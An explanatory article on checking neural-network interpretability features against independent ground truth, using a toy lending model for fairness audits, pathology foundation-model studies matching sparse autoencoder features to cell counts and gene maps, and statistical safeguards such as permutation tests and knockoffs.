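# Checking interpretability features against ground truth, and using them in fairness audits

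## Learned features, ground truth and the claims of a fairness audit

A trained neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers before it produces an output, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network whose activation (its numerical value on a given input) researchers interpret as representing some property of the input, such as whether a text mentions a bridge or whether a patient is elderly. This interpretation may be wrong, so researchers validate it by comparing the feature's activations with ground truth, meaning a count, record or label obtained without using the feature.

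Some of these properties are sensitive attributes, such as race, sex or age, for which unequal treatment is legally restricted or contested. A feature that reliably tracks race inside a lending system looks like evidence of discrimination. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the claim is that the system encodes race, that it uses race, or that its outcomes differ between racial groups. A toy loan model is enough to show how these claims differ.

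### A loan model and its activations

Suppose a bank trains a network to approve or reject loan applications in a town with two neighbourhoods. The town comes from *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), which used it to study lending statistics. Everyone in one neighbourhood has a high income, and everyone in the other has a low income. Two racial groups, A and B, live in both neighbourhoods, but in different proportions.

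| Applicants | Group A | Group B | Network's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 70 | 30 | approves all |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 30 | 70 | rejects all |

An application enters the network as numbers for income, debts and years at the current address. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. The results are that layer's activations. A layer of 500 units represents each applicant as a list of 500 activations, or equivalently as a point in a 500-dimensional space.

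A single unit usually doesn't stand for one concept, such as income or debt. Single units often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all 500 units. To get a direction's activation for one applicant, they multiply each of the applicant's 500 numbers by the matching weight and add up the products. Most of the methods in use assume that every concept lies along a straight direction, but this is doubtful, and the survey lists counterexamples.

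### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict a label. In its linear form it computes

ŷ = g(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and g turns the sum into a probability. To probe the loan network for race, the researcher needs to know each applicant's race in advance, trains the probe on some applicants and scores its predictions on the others. The vector w is itself a direction, so a successful probe also yields a feature. Researchers keep probes simple on purpose. A complicated one can work out the property for itself from scraps of information in the activations, and its success then reveals little about what the network represents. Failure is hard to read too: Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that the property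 is absent.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the encoder computes the activation of feature i from the model's activations x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

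ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up feature directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its feature's activation, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts e, b, d and c to make the following loss small, on average over a large number of inputs:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

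The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the weight of the second relative to the first. The second term includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making anything sparser. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on a language model had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

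These features have no names until someone labels them. A person might look at the applicants who activate feature 4,127 most strongly, notice that they all seem to run their own businesses, and label the feature "self-employed". That label is a guess based on a few extreme cases, and validation checks whether it holds for the other applicants.

### What makes ground truth independent

A good label will be associated with the feature if the interpretation is right, but the procedure that produced the label has to be independent of the feature. Medicine has long dealt with this problem, because every new diagnostic test has to be measured against a trusted reference. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes several ways this comparison can go wrong. If doctors use the new test in reaching the diagnosis that serves as the reference, the test is partly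 compared with itself and looks more accurate than it is. If the person reading the reference scan knows that the new test came out positive, that person may search harder for disease. An analyst who sorts applicants into "self-employed" and "employee" while looking at the feature's activations makes the same mistake.

The loan town shows a less obvious failure, in which inferring applicants' groups exaggerates the gap in approval rates. American credit card and car loan companies are not allowed to require applicants to state their race, so regulators and auditors have often inferred it from surname and address. These are proxies, variables that carry information about a sensitive attribute without naming it. In the town, the natural rule is to put everyone in the high-income neighbourhood into group A and everyone else into group B. The rule is right for 140 of the 200 applicants, but it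 gives approval rates of 100% for the inferred group A and 0% for the inferred group B, a gap of 100 percentage points. The true rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points.

Chen and colleagues trace the exaggeration to which people are misclassified. The 30 members of group B whom the rule counts as A are exactly the members of group B who got loans. A feature that tracks income would likewise match the inferred race perfectly but the real race only loosely, because income, address and the inferred label all carry the same information. So the race label should come from a source other than the model's inputs, such as applicants' own statements of their race. In one real case, a method that inferred race from surnames and addresses supported a $98 million fine against an American car lender, and the case drew criticism partly because the method appeared to overestimate disparities.

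Independent labels can still be wrong. Pavlou and colleagues point out that errors in the reference can raise or lower measured accuracy, depending on whether the test and the reference tend to be wrong about the same people. Shared errors make a feature look more accurate than it is, while unrelated errors in the records make a good feature look mediocre.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) note in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that researchers have little understanding of the true features of realistic models, and that concepts that make sense to people may not match a model's internal computations. A match between a feature and a payroll record therefore supports the claim that the feature correlates with self-employment, but does not establish that the network divides up applicants that way.

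### Scoring the agreement

For counts, the usual score is the Pearson correlation. Suppose someone reads a feature as the number of payments an applicant has missed, and the bank's ledger supplies the actual number. With aᵢ as the feature's activation for applicant i, cᵢ as the count, and bars for averages, the correlation is

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[ Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (cᵢ − c̄)² ]

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. It does not depend on units, which is useful because activations have no natural unit. Activations of 0, 2 and 4 against counts of 0, 1 and 2 give r = 1, although each activation is twice the count. A high r means that the feature rises and falls with the count, but one would still need to calibrate the feature before reading a count from it.

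The usual score for yes-or-no labels is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, a feature in the loan network that is 1 for high income and 0 for low can be scored as a detector of group A. If one applicant is drawn at random from each group, only the member of A has a high income in 49% of pairs, only the member of B does in 9%, and the two tie in 42%. Adding half the ties gives an AUROC of 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. The same feature would score 1 against the race labels inferred from neighbourhood.

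Computing an AUROC doesn't require a cutoff, so nobody can make the test look better than it is by picking one after seeing the results. A high AUROC can still be misleading, because among thousands of features some will match a label by chance, and some, like this one, will match because they track something correlated with the label.

### What a fairness audit measures

An audit is a structured evaluation of whether a system meets some standard. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which regulates automated hiring tools, defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that must include a test of the tool's disparate impact, meaning its unequal effect on groups defined by race, ethnicity or sex. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) explains that most audits of language models are black-box, meaning that the auditor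 submits inputs and looks at outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations, which an auditor needs in order to use learned features.

The standard itself is usually a comparison of rates between groups, and the difference between two groups in a selection rate or an error rate is a fairness gap. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions:

P(approve | A) = P(approve | B)

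The loan network misses demographic parity by 40 points. The same comparison can be expressed as an impact ratio, which *The Rules of the City of New York* define as one category's selection rate (the share of candidates who move forward) divided by the rate of the most selected category. For the loan network the ratio is 30/70, or about 0.43. The four-fifths rule, a long-standing guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, sets a minimum of 0.8. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of that rule.

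Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compares only people whose true outcome is the same. It requires

P(approve | A, Y = y) = P(approve | B, Y = y)

both for those who would repay (Y = 1) and for those who would default (Y = 0). In other words, true-positive rates must match across groups, and so must false-positive rates. Suppose that in the loan town every high-income applicant would repay and every low-income applicant would default. The network then approves exactly the right people. Its true-positive rate is 100% in both groups, its false-positive rate is 0% in both, and it satisfies equalized odds perfectly while failing demographic parity by a wide margin. Hardt and colleagues count this as a flaw in demographic parity, which forbids a perfect predictor whenever repayment is correlated with race. They also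 object that a bank could satisfy parity by picking good applicants from one group and bad ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. A real bank has an extra difficulty with equalized odds, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

### Encoded, used, and unequal in outcome

A model encodes an attribute if someone can recover the attribute from its internal activations. It uses the attribute if changing its internal representation of the attribute changes the output. Probes and validated features provide evidence of encoding, but testing for use requires an intervention such as ablation or steering. Ablation removes a feature from the activations, for instance by subtracting the activations' component along the feature's direction, and measures how the output changes. Steering raises or lowers a feature's activation, typically by adding a multiple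 of its direction, and also measures the effect on the output. Fairness gaps measure unequal outcomes, and an auditor can calculate them without examining the model's internals.

A model can encode a property without using it. Suppose the bank's form also asks which language the applicant speaks at home, and in this town the answer predicts race almost perfectly. The first layer passes the answer along, but the later layers put zero weight on it because income already determines every decision. A probe for race will score close to 1, but ablating the direction it found will change none of the 200 decisions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) makes the general point that a probe can extract a property with high accuracy even when the task does not require it.

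However, unchanged decisions after the ablation do not prove that the network does not use race, because it may be using a second copy of the information elsewhere in its activations, as Barez and colleagues caution. Changed decisions can also mislead. If the language question is again taken off the form, a probe's best guess at race comes from income, so the "race direction" it finds is really the income direction, and ablating it will wreck the network's decisions. An auditor who reported that the network relies on race would be naming the wrong variable. Relying on a proxy for race may still be bad enough, but that is a question of law and ethics, and it is easier to argue about when everyone knows which variable is under discussion.

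A network that uses group membership does not necessarily produce unequal outcomes either. Chen and colleagues describe a second lending policy for the same town that favours group B at every income level. It approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. Overall, it approves 55% of A and 45% of B, which narrows the gap to 10 points and raises the impact ratio to 0.82, above the four-fifths threshold. If the adjustment is doubled, so that B's rates are 90% and 40%, both groups have an overall rate of 55%, and a network with this policy satisfies demographic parity exactly. Yet steering its representation of a group B applicant towards group A would cut that person's chance of a loan by 20 points in either neighbourhood. If repayment follows income as before, the policy also fails equalized odds by 20 points, so whether the outcomes count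 as equal depends on the criterion. Hardt and colleagues give a case where a score has to take group membership into account to satisfy equalized odds.

Outcomes can also be unequal without any use of race. The loan network started this way, approving on income alone and leaving a gap of 40 points. An auditor cannot always tell from the outcomes whether a network used race. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two constructed worlds. In one, the best score for predicting repayment adds group membership to another variable, such as the applicant's financial activity. In the other, the best score is the applicant's wealth alone. Most people would call the first score profiling and be more comfortable with the second, but the joint statistics of score, group and repayment are identical in the two worlds, so any test based only on those statistics must give both scores the same result. They add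 that access to the input variables hardly helps unless someone attaches meaning to the variables or makes assumptions about what causes what.

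## Features compared with cell counts in pathology images

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. The routine stain, hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colours cell nuclei purple and most other material pink. Cells can be counted, so a researcher who suspects that a feature represents a kind of cell can check this against cell counts.

In *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings* (2024), Le, Shen and colleagues at PathAI, a Boston company that makes pathology software, applied this idea to the company's foundation model, PLUTO. A foundation model is a general-purpose network, trained on a large body of data, that other programs build on. PLUTO converts a small square of a slide, called a patch, into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Other programs work from those numbers, and PLUTO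 itself makes no diagnosis. The embedding corresponds to a layer's activations in the loan network.

### From looking at patches to counting cells

The study had two versions in 2024. In the July version, Le and colleagues judged features by eye. For each of the embedding's 384 dimensions, they compared patches with very low values to patches with very high values. Dimension 27 was higher for large cells than for small ones, but it was also higher for purple backgrounds than for red ones and for compact cells than for elongated ones. Most dimensions mixed properties in this way.

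They then trained an SAE with 3,072 features, eight for every dimension, and looked at the patches that activated each feature most. Some features seemed to represent a biological structure, such as red blood cells or dense lymphoid tissue. Others seemed to represent fibres running in one direction, and a few seemed to represent flaws in the slide, such as blur or surgical ink. These labels were guesses based on the most strongly activating patches, like the label "self-employed" in the loan example.

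In the December version, Le and colleagues tested the guesses against cell counts. The SAE again had 3,072 features but was now trained on 1.1 million patches. A separate PathAI model, PathExplore, detected the cells in each patch and sorted them by type. Le and colleagues then correlated the features' activations with the counts across patches and reported the best-correlated feature for each cell type. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in the counts that a straight-line prediction from the feature explains.

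| Cell type | What the cell is | Best correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma cell | immune cell that makes antibodies | 0.70 | 49% |
| Lymphocyte | immune cell, such as a T or B cell | 0.63 | 40% |
| Macrophage | immune cell that engulfs debris and microbes | 0.38 | 14% |
| Cancer cell | tumour cell | 0.37 | 14% |
| Fibroblast | cell that builds connective tissue | 0.21 | 4% |

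The results for plasma cells and lymphocytes are good for single features learned without cell labels. But the plasma cell feature leaves half of the variance in plasma cell counts unexplained, and the fibroblast feature explains only 4% of the variance in fibroblast counts, which is too little to estimate them. The table also shows only the best-matching features among thousands of candidates, and selecting features this way creates statistical problems.

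PLUTO may still encode a cell count that scores low in the table, because the information may be spread over many features, none of which follows the count closely. In the July version, Le and colleagues tested how much a combination can recover by fitting linear regressions from the embedding to measurements of the cell nucleus at the centre of each patch. These regressions are probes for a quantity instead of a yes-or-no label. Their predictions correlated with the area of the nucleus at 0.59 to 0.69, depending on the organ, and with its colour saturation at 0.84 to 0.91. A regression fitted to breast tumours worked about as well on prostate tumours as one fitted to prostate tumours.

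### The controls

The correlation of 0.70 is more interesting because no single dimension of the raw embedding tracked plasma cells closely. The best, dimension 148, reached only 0.29, or 8% of the variance. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because its best feature was chosen from 3,072 candidates and the embedding's from only 384, but the gap is large.

Le and colleagues also tested whether any competent image model would have such features. This was plausible because patches full of immune cells are crowded with small dark nuclei, which a model can detect without training on pathology. They repeated the analysis with DINO, a model trained on ordinary photographs, and did not find the cell-type features, so they concluded that the features were specific to the model trained on pathology.

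They also tracked the features across PLUTO's layers and found that the biological features developed with depth. The cell-type features appeared again in slides from a second collection, CPTAC (the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium), so they were not specific to the first set of slides.

The last control concerned scanners, because different machines produce slightly different colours and sharpness from the same tissue, and a model can learn to recognise the machine. Le and colleagues checked five chosen features and reported that the model eventually became robust to scanner type, but this result covers only those five of the 3,072 features. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, looked for scanner information directly, in a different pathology model. They took 8,141 prostate tissue samples, each imaged under two acquisition protocols, and trained an SAE, then a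 linear classifier on its features to identify the protocol. Some features encoded the protocol. Setting those features to zero before training a model to predict relapse improved its performance on images from other protocols.

Both findings can be true, since a plasma cell feature may be unaffected by the scanner while another feature depends on it. The second feature may be the greater concern for a fairness audit, because if two hospitals use different scanners and treat different populations, that feature is also a proxy for the patients' group.

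### An entropy score for specificity

A feature can correlate well with plasma cells and still not be a plasma cell feature. Immune cells gather in inflamed tissue, so a feature for inflammation in general would correlate with several types at once. Le and colleagues measured specificity with entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. A feature's association with the five cell types becomes five shares, p₁ to p₅, which add up to 1, and the score is

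H = −Σₖ pₖ log₁₀ pₖ

where a share of zero contributes nothing. A feature tied to one cell type has a share of 1 and four shares of 0, so H = 0. A feature spread evenly has five shares of 0.2, and H = log₁₀ 5, or about 0.70, the maximum.

Suppose a feature has shares of 0.6 for plasma cells, 0.2 for lymphocytes and 0.2 for macrophages. The logarithm of 0.6 is −0.222, so plasma cells contribute 0.6 × 0.222 = 0.133. The logarithm of 0.2 is −0.699, so each of the other two types contributes 0.2 × 0.699 = 0.140. The total is 0.41. A feature with shares of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 has a total of 0.65.

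These invented features are close to the actual results, which were an entropy of 0.42 for the SAE and 0.65 for the raw embedding. Raising 10 to the power of the entropy gives the number of cell types an evenly spread feature with that score would cover. The embedding's score is equivalent to 4.5 cell types, which is barely specific, and the SAE's is equivalent to 2.6. The SAE clearly separated the cell types better than the embedding did, but "monosemantic", the field's word for a feature with a single meaning, is a generous description of a score equivalent to two or three types.

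The score also covers only the five cell types. A feature that responded to both plasma cells and red ink would still get a perfect 0, because the counts don't include ink.

### Who counted the cells

The ground-truth cell counts in this study come from PathAI's *PathExplore* rather than from counting by hand. The PathExplore page describes a set of AI models that detect and classify the cells on an H&E slide and supply more than 600 measurements per sample, for research use only. The ground truth is therefore the output of another network from the same company, run on the same images.

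PathExplore and PLUTO may be more closely related than that. In reporting PathExplore's launch on the company's slide-viewing platform, CLP, a trade publication for clinical laboratories, describes it as powered by PLUTO. It is unclear from that report whether the version that counted the cells in 2024 already ran on PLUTO. If it did, the counts were derived from the same embeddings they were supposed to test, and a match would mainly show that PathExplore and the SAE had found the same information in them.

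That would also bias the comparison with DINO, which was trained on photographs. Counts computed from PLUTO's embeddings would fit PLUTO's features better than DINO's, regardless of how well the two models represent cells.

Even if PathExplore shared nothing with PLUTO except the image, the two could make the same mistakes, as a diagnostic test and its reference can. Standvoss, Hägele and colleagues (2026) note in *Atlas H&E-TME* that H&E is sometimes not enough to tell similar cells apart with certainty, and they give macrophages and plasma cells as the main examples. Plasma cells had the highest correlation in the 2024 study (0.70). If both networks mistake the same other cells for plasma cells, that correlation partly reflects their shared errors.

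Human labels made from H&E have a similar weakness. Tempus, an American diagnostics company, measured how well pathologists agreed on which cells were lymphocytes. Their F1 score, where 1 is complete agreement, was 0.58 when they worked from H&E and 0.75 when they worked from antibody stains, which colour cells according to the proteins they contain. Tempus's cell detector appeared to find 28% too many cells when compared with the H&E labels, but 3% too many when compared with the antibody labels.

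Standvoss and colleagues built a better reference by using the same slice of tissue twice. They stained it with H&E, scanned it, bleached it and restained it with five antibody stains. Five pathologists labelled each cell from the H&E image alone, then labelled it again ten days later with the antibody image laid over the H&E image. The majority vote from the second round became the reference. Agreement between the pathologists improved substantially, but the procedure is expensive, and the cohort was 30 slides. Labelling a million patches this way is impractical, so researchers use automatic counts instead.

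There is some evidence that PathExplore's counts follow real biology. PathAI reports that its lymphocyte measurements correlate with molecular markers of lymphocytes, such as activity of the gene CD8A. The July version of the study also included a test that needed no cell counts, in which Le and colleagues used embeddings to predict the activity of individual genes measured in the tissue. A regression fitted to a breast cancer sample predicted COL1A2, a gene for collagen, in an ovarian cancer sample with a correlation of 0.83. A similar test for a tumour marker, WFDC2, gave 0.53. These results are for combinations of raw dimensions, not for SAE features, but the labels came from a molecular measurement that PLUTO could not have influenced.

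### Pathologists as the yardstick

The PathAI group revised the study in 2025 as *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*. The group again compared features with cell counts and reported the same main findings, including the contrast with natural images. It also added a discussion of the limits of SAEs and acknowledged that complete monosemanticity would take more work, which is consistent with an entropy of 0.42.

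In *Histoscope*, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) used pathologists' judgments instead of cell counts. Two pathologists judged, in a blinded study, whether the images that activated a feature showed a single concept. The features came from UNI, another pathology foundation model, applied to colorectal tissue. The released SAE has 49,152 features and keeps the 250 largest activations per patch, according to its page, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*.

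The Histoscope software had already labelled each feature monosemantic if it picked out one diagnostic class and polysemantic if it did not. The pathologists confirmed all 50 monosemantic labels. They also judged 32 of the 38 features labelled polysemantic to be monosemantic, mostly because these followed a visible structure that occurs in several diagnoses.

So the automatic score wrongly marked the feature as muddled because two sets of categories did not match. The entropy score can be wrong for the same reason. A feature for inflamed tissue would be active across lymphocytes, plasma cells and macrophages and score badly, although a pathologist would immediately recognise it as one thing. However, a pathologist's approval is a weaker test than a correlation in one respect, because it shows only that the images look alike, not that the feature is active wherever the structure occurs.

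Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, showed pathologists generated images of a feature's effect as well as the images that activated it most. They trained an SAE on embeddings from the model Virchow2, raised one feature at a time, and used an image generator to turn the altered embedding into a picture of tissue. As they raised a feature labelled "lymphocyte", the generated tissue filled with lymphocytes. This isolates a feature better than comparing real patches, which may differ in many ways, but the pathologists' judgments then also depend on how the generator renders the change.

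### Gene expression as the yardstick

The most independent reference so far comes from gene activity. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) used tissue sections on which an instrument had recorded the position of individual RNA transcripts, the working copies of active genes. Each cell type has marker genes, so places where transcripts of MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1 are all unusually common, for instance, probably contain plasma cells. Vilars and colleagues used such markers to map 52 cell identities on 27 sections from 13 organs, without using the H&E image. A pathologist then checked that the maps made sense against the tissue.

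Their benchmark, BioScore, asks whether a model has a group of SAE features that is active where a cell identity is and inactive elsewhere. They clustered each model's features into 3,000 groups, so that a model with a larger SAE would not get more chances at a lucky match. For each identity they kept the group with the best score

Q = ρ − 3U

where ρ is the correlation between the group's activation and the identity's map, and U is a penalty for following other identities too.

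The penalty allows for cell types that occur near each other. Suppose a group correlates at 0.6 with plasma cells, and the maps of plasma cells and B cells correlate at 0.5. A pure plasma cell group would then correlate with B cells at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 because the two cell types occur together. If the actual correlation is 0.5, the group is penalized for the excess of 0.2. U is the root mean square of such excesses over all the other identities. With 25 others and no further excess, U = √(0.2²/25) = 0.04, and Q = 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48. The entropy score makes no such allowance, so a pure plasma cell feature would lose points because lymphocytes are nearby.

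Vilars and colleagues scored eight pathology models and three models trained on natural images. PLUTO was not among them, so this tests the 2024 study's general claims rather than repeating it. The broad contrast held, with every pathology model scoring between 0.299 and 0.371 and every natural-image model between 0.214 and 0.232. The gap remained when the SAEs were retrained from different random starting points and when their size was changed.

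The results for individual cell types weaken the claim that cell-type features are unique to pathology models. For T and B lymphocytes and ovarian carcinoma cells, natural-image models had feature groups that followed the gene maps about as well as those of the pathology models. The pathology models' advantage was largest for other cell types, such as the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, where their average correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the natural-image models.

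Immune cells were also harder than other cells for every model, whereas in the 2024 study the two best results were both for immune cells. This could be because BioScore has 31 immune identities, including fine subdivisions that PathExplore does not make. BioScore's patches are also 120 micrometres across, about twice the width of those in the July 2024 version, and Vilars and colleagues suspect that small, scattered cells get lost in them. Or the H&E counts may have inflated the earlier results for immune features, because those counts identify cells by appearance, so a feature gets credit for detecting a cell that only looks like a plasma cell. The published results don't separate these explanations. Fibroblasts, the weakest type in 2024, don't help because the gene panels lacked their main markers.

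Vilars and colleagues also ran supervised probes on the same embeddings. The probes correlated more strongly with the identities than the best feature groups did, averaging 0.33 to 0.54 against 0.21 to 0.37. This gap supports the earlier caution about the fibroblast result, since an embedding usually carries more information about a cell type than its best single feature does. The two methods ranked the 11 models in much the same order.

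### Encoding without a decision

A high correlation in one of these studies shows that a model encodes a property and that a single direction or group of features carries much of the information about it. This is more than a probe shows, because the SAE found the feature without labels. But the correlation does not show whether the feature affects any decision. PLUTO by itself outputs only an embedding, so the plasma cell feature cannot influence a decision until someone attaches another program.

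In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) describe a system that grades prostate cancer from SAE features, some of which they had tied to tissue structures outlined by pathologists. When they set the features for a grade's structures to zero, 49% to 98% of the system's predictions of that grade disappeared. Removing random features of similar activity had a smaller effect, which is evidence that the system uses the structure-linked features to assign grades.

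The 2024 study correlated features with cell counts, not with patient attributes such as race, sex or age. Its method could be useful for fairness audits, but it did not test whether medical images reveal those attributes. An audit could replace PathExplore's cell counts with patients' recorded attributes. These labels would be more independent than the counts, since a patient's self-reported race does not come from the slide. However, the effective sample size would be smaller than the number of patches. Cell counts vary from patch to patch, but recorded race is the same for every patch from one patient, so 100,000 patches from 50 patients contain only 50 independent labels.

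## Statistical errors in matching features to labels

If a researcher has only fifty independent labels and searches thousands of features for the best match, some feature will match by chance. More data solves that problem, but a match can also mislead for reasons other than chance, and some of those get harder to notice as the sample grows.

### The best of many features

Suppose that an SAE's 3,072 features are pure noise, and a researcher compares all of them with the plasma cell counts of 200 images. A single noise feature will have a correlation of about zero, give or take 0.07. The best of the 3,072 will look much better. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out how large the largest chance correlation tends to be. For p independent features and n images, it behaves like

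max |r| ≈ max(|Z₁|, …, |Zₚ|) / √n

where each Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The largest of 3,072 draws is typically about 3.7 in absolute value, and 3.7/√200 is 0.26. One time in twenty, the best noise feature will exceed 0.30. With 50 images it typically reaches about 0.5. The pathology study's best fibroblast correlation, 0.21, would be worthless if it came from 200 independent images, while its 0.70 for plasma cells would be far beyond luck.

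Combining features makes the problem worse. Fan and colleagues give an example with measurements of 47,292 gene probes from 90 people. A standard algorithm picked 25 of the probes to predict the activity of one gene, and its predictions correlated with the real values at 0.92. That correlation should be compared with the best that any 25 of the 47,292 could reach by chance, which grows quickly with the number of variables picked. The same applies when a researcher fits a probe to many features and scores it on the same images.

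A max-statistic permutation test estimates how strongly the best feature would correlate with the labels by chance, without assuming that the features are independent or normally distributed. The researcher shuffles the labels among the images, recomputes all 3,072 correlations and records only the largest absolute value. After a thousand shuffles, the researcher has a thousand maxima that arose by chance. If 12 of them are at least as large as the largest absolute correlation with the real labels, the corrected p-value is about 0.01.

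Recording the maximum works because a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its largest statistic exceeds the threshold, as the brain-imaging paper *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains. The shuffling also keeps each image's activations together, which preserves the correlations between features. The usual alternative, Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. It misses more real effects, according to *PERMUTOOLS*, which describes a software package for permutation tests.

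The researcher must shuffle recorded race between patients, who are the independent units, and give all of a patient's patches the same shuffled label. If the researcher shuffled the patches separately, almost any feature that differed between patients would pass the test.

### Random networks

Even a correct permutation test can only reject the hypothesis that features and labels are unrelated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should also compare their results with those from an untrained network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content, because they did not correct for the number of spots tested.

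The 2025 paper includes a similar demonstration using a language model, BERT, with randomly set weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The individual correlations were weak, and correction for multiple testing should remove them. Correction doesn't help when a result is well above chance but no better than the same method gets from a random network. A random network still maps different words to different activations, so a probe can detect the word "terrible" without the network having learned anything about reviews.

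Comparison with a random network matters less in an audit that claims only that someone could recover race from the activations, since that is true of a random network too. The comparison is essential for the stronger claim that training taught the model to represent race.

### Held-out selection and knockoffs

A simpler way to guard against lucky matches is to choose the feature on one half of the data and score it on the other. With 100 noise images in each half, the winning feature would typically have a correlation of 0.36 in the first half and between −0.2 and 0.2 in the second. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes scoring a feature on the same half used to choose it as circular analysis, or "double dipping". As with shuffling, the data should be split by patient, so that no patient contributes patches to both halves.

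Researchers also search in the opposite direction, starting with one feature and trying many labels on it. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived error bounds for this search. For one label chosen in advance, the observed AUROC is within

√[ ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ]

of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, where ρ is the share of positive cases. With 200 images, half of them positive, and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.19. If only 10 of the images are positive, it is 0.44, which makes the bound nearly useless. Trying more labels widens the margin further, because δ has to be divided by their number. These are worst-case bounds and the typical error is smaller, but they show why small minorities are a problem for validation. Yan and colleagues also suggest repeating the search on random resamples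 of the data and reporting a set of plausible labels instead of a single winner.

Model-X knockoffs are for a researcher who wants a list of relevant features and can tolerate a few mistakes in it. The researcher generates a fake partner, or knockoff, for every feature. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real features, but the procedure that makes them never sees the labels. A model then learns to predict the labels from real features and knockoffs together, and each feature gets the score

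W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

For an irrelevant feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. The researcher keeps every feature with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

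If 60 features score above t and 5 score below −t, the ratio is (1 + 5)/60 = 0.1, which just meets the threshold for q = 0.1. The procedure then keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of mistakes in such lists, at or below 10%.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, and the procedure selected 129 of them at q = 0.1. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow, because knockoffs limit false selections and not the number of real features left out.

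The 10% guarantee also requires knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, which weakens the guarantee because SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. In an audit, keeping only the most active features before the test begins could discard a rare feature that represents a small religious group. Knockoffs also test whether a feature adds information to the others, so a feature that tracks race could drop out because several similar features also track it.

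### Errors in the measurements

Selection inflates correlations, while random measurement error shrinks them. The standard attenuation formula is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the feature × reliability of the label)

Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that reflects real differences between cases, and measuring the same cases twice gives an estimate of it. If the true correlation between two measurements is 0.8 and their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.63, or about 0.63. With the same reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would appear as only about 0.79.

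A feature's activation will change if a technician scans the slide again or cuts the next slice of the same tissue. These changes are error if the feature is supposed to describe the patient, so a feature can be unreliable even though the network computes the same activation every time it processes the same file.

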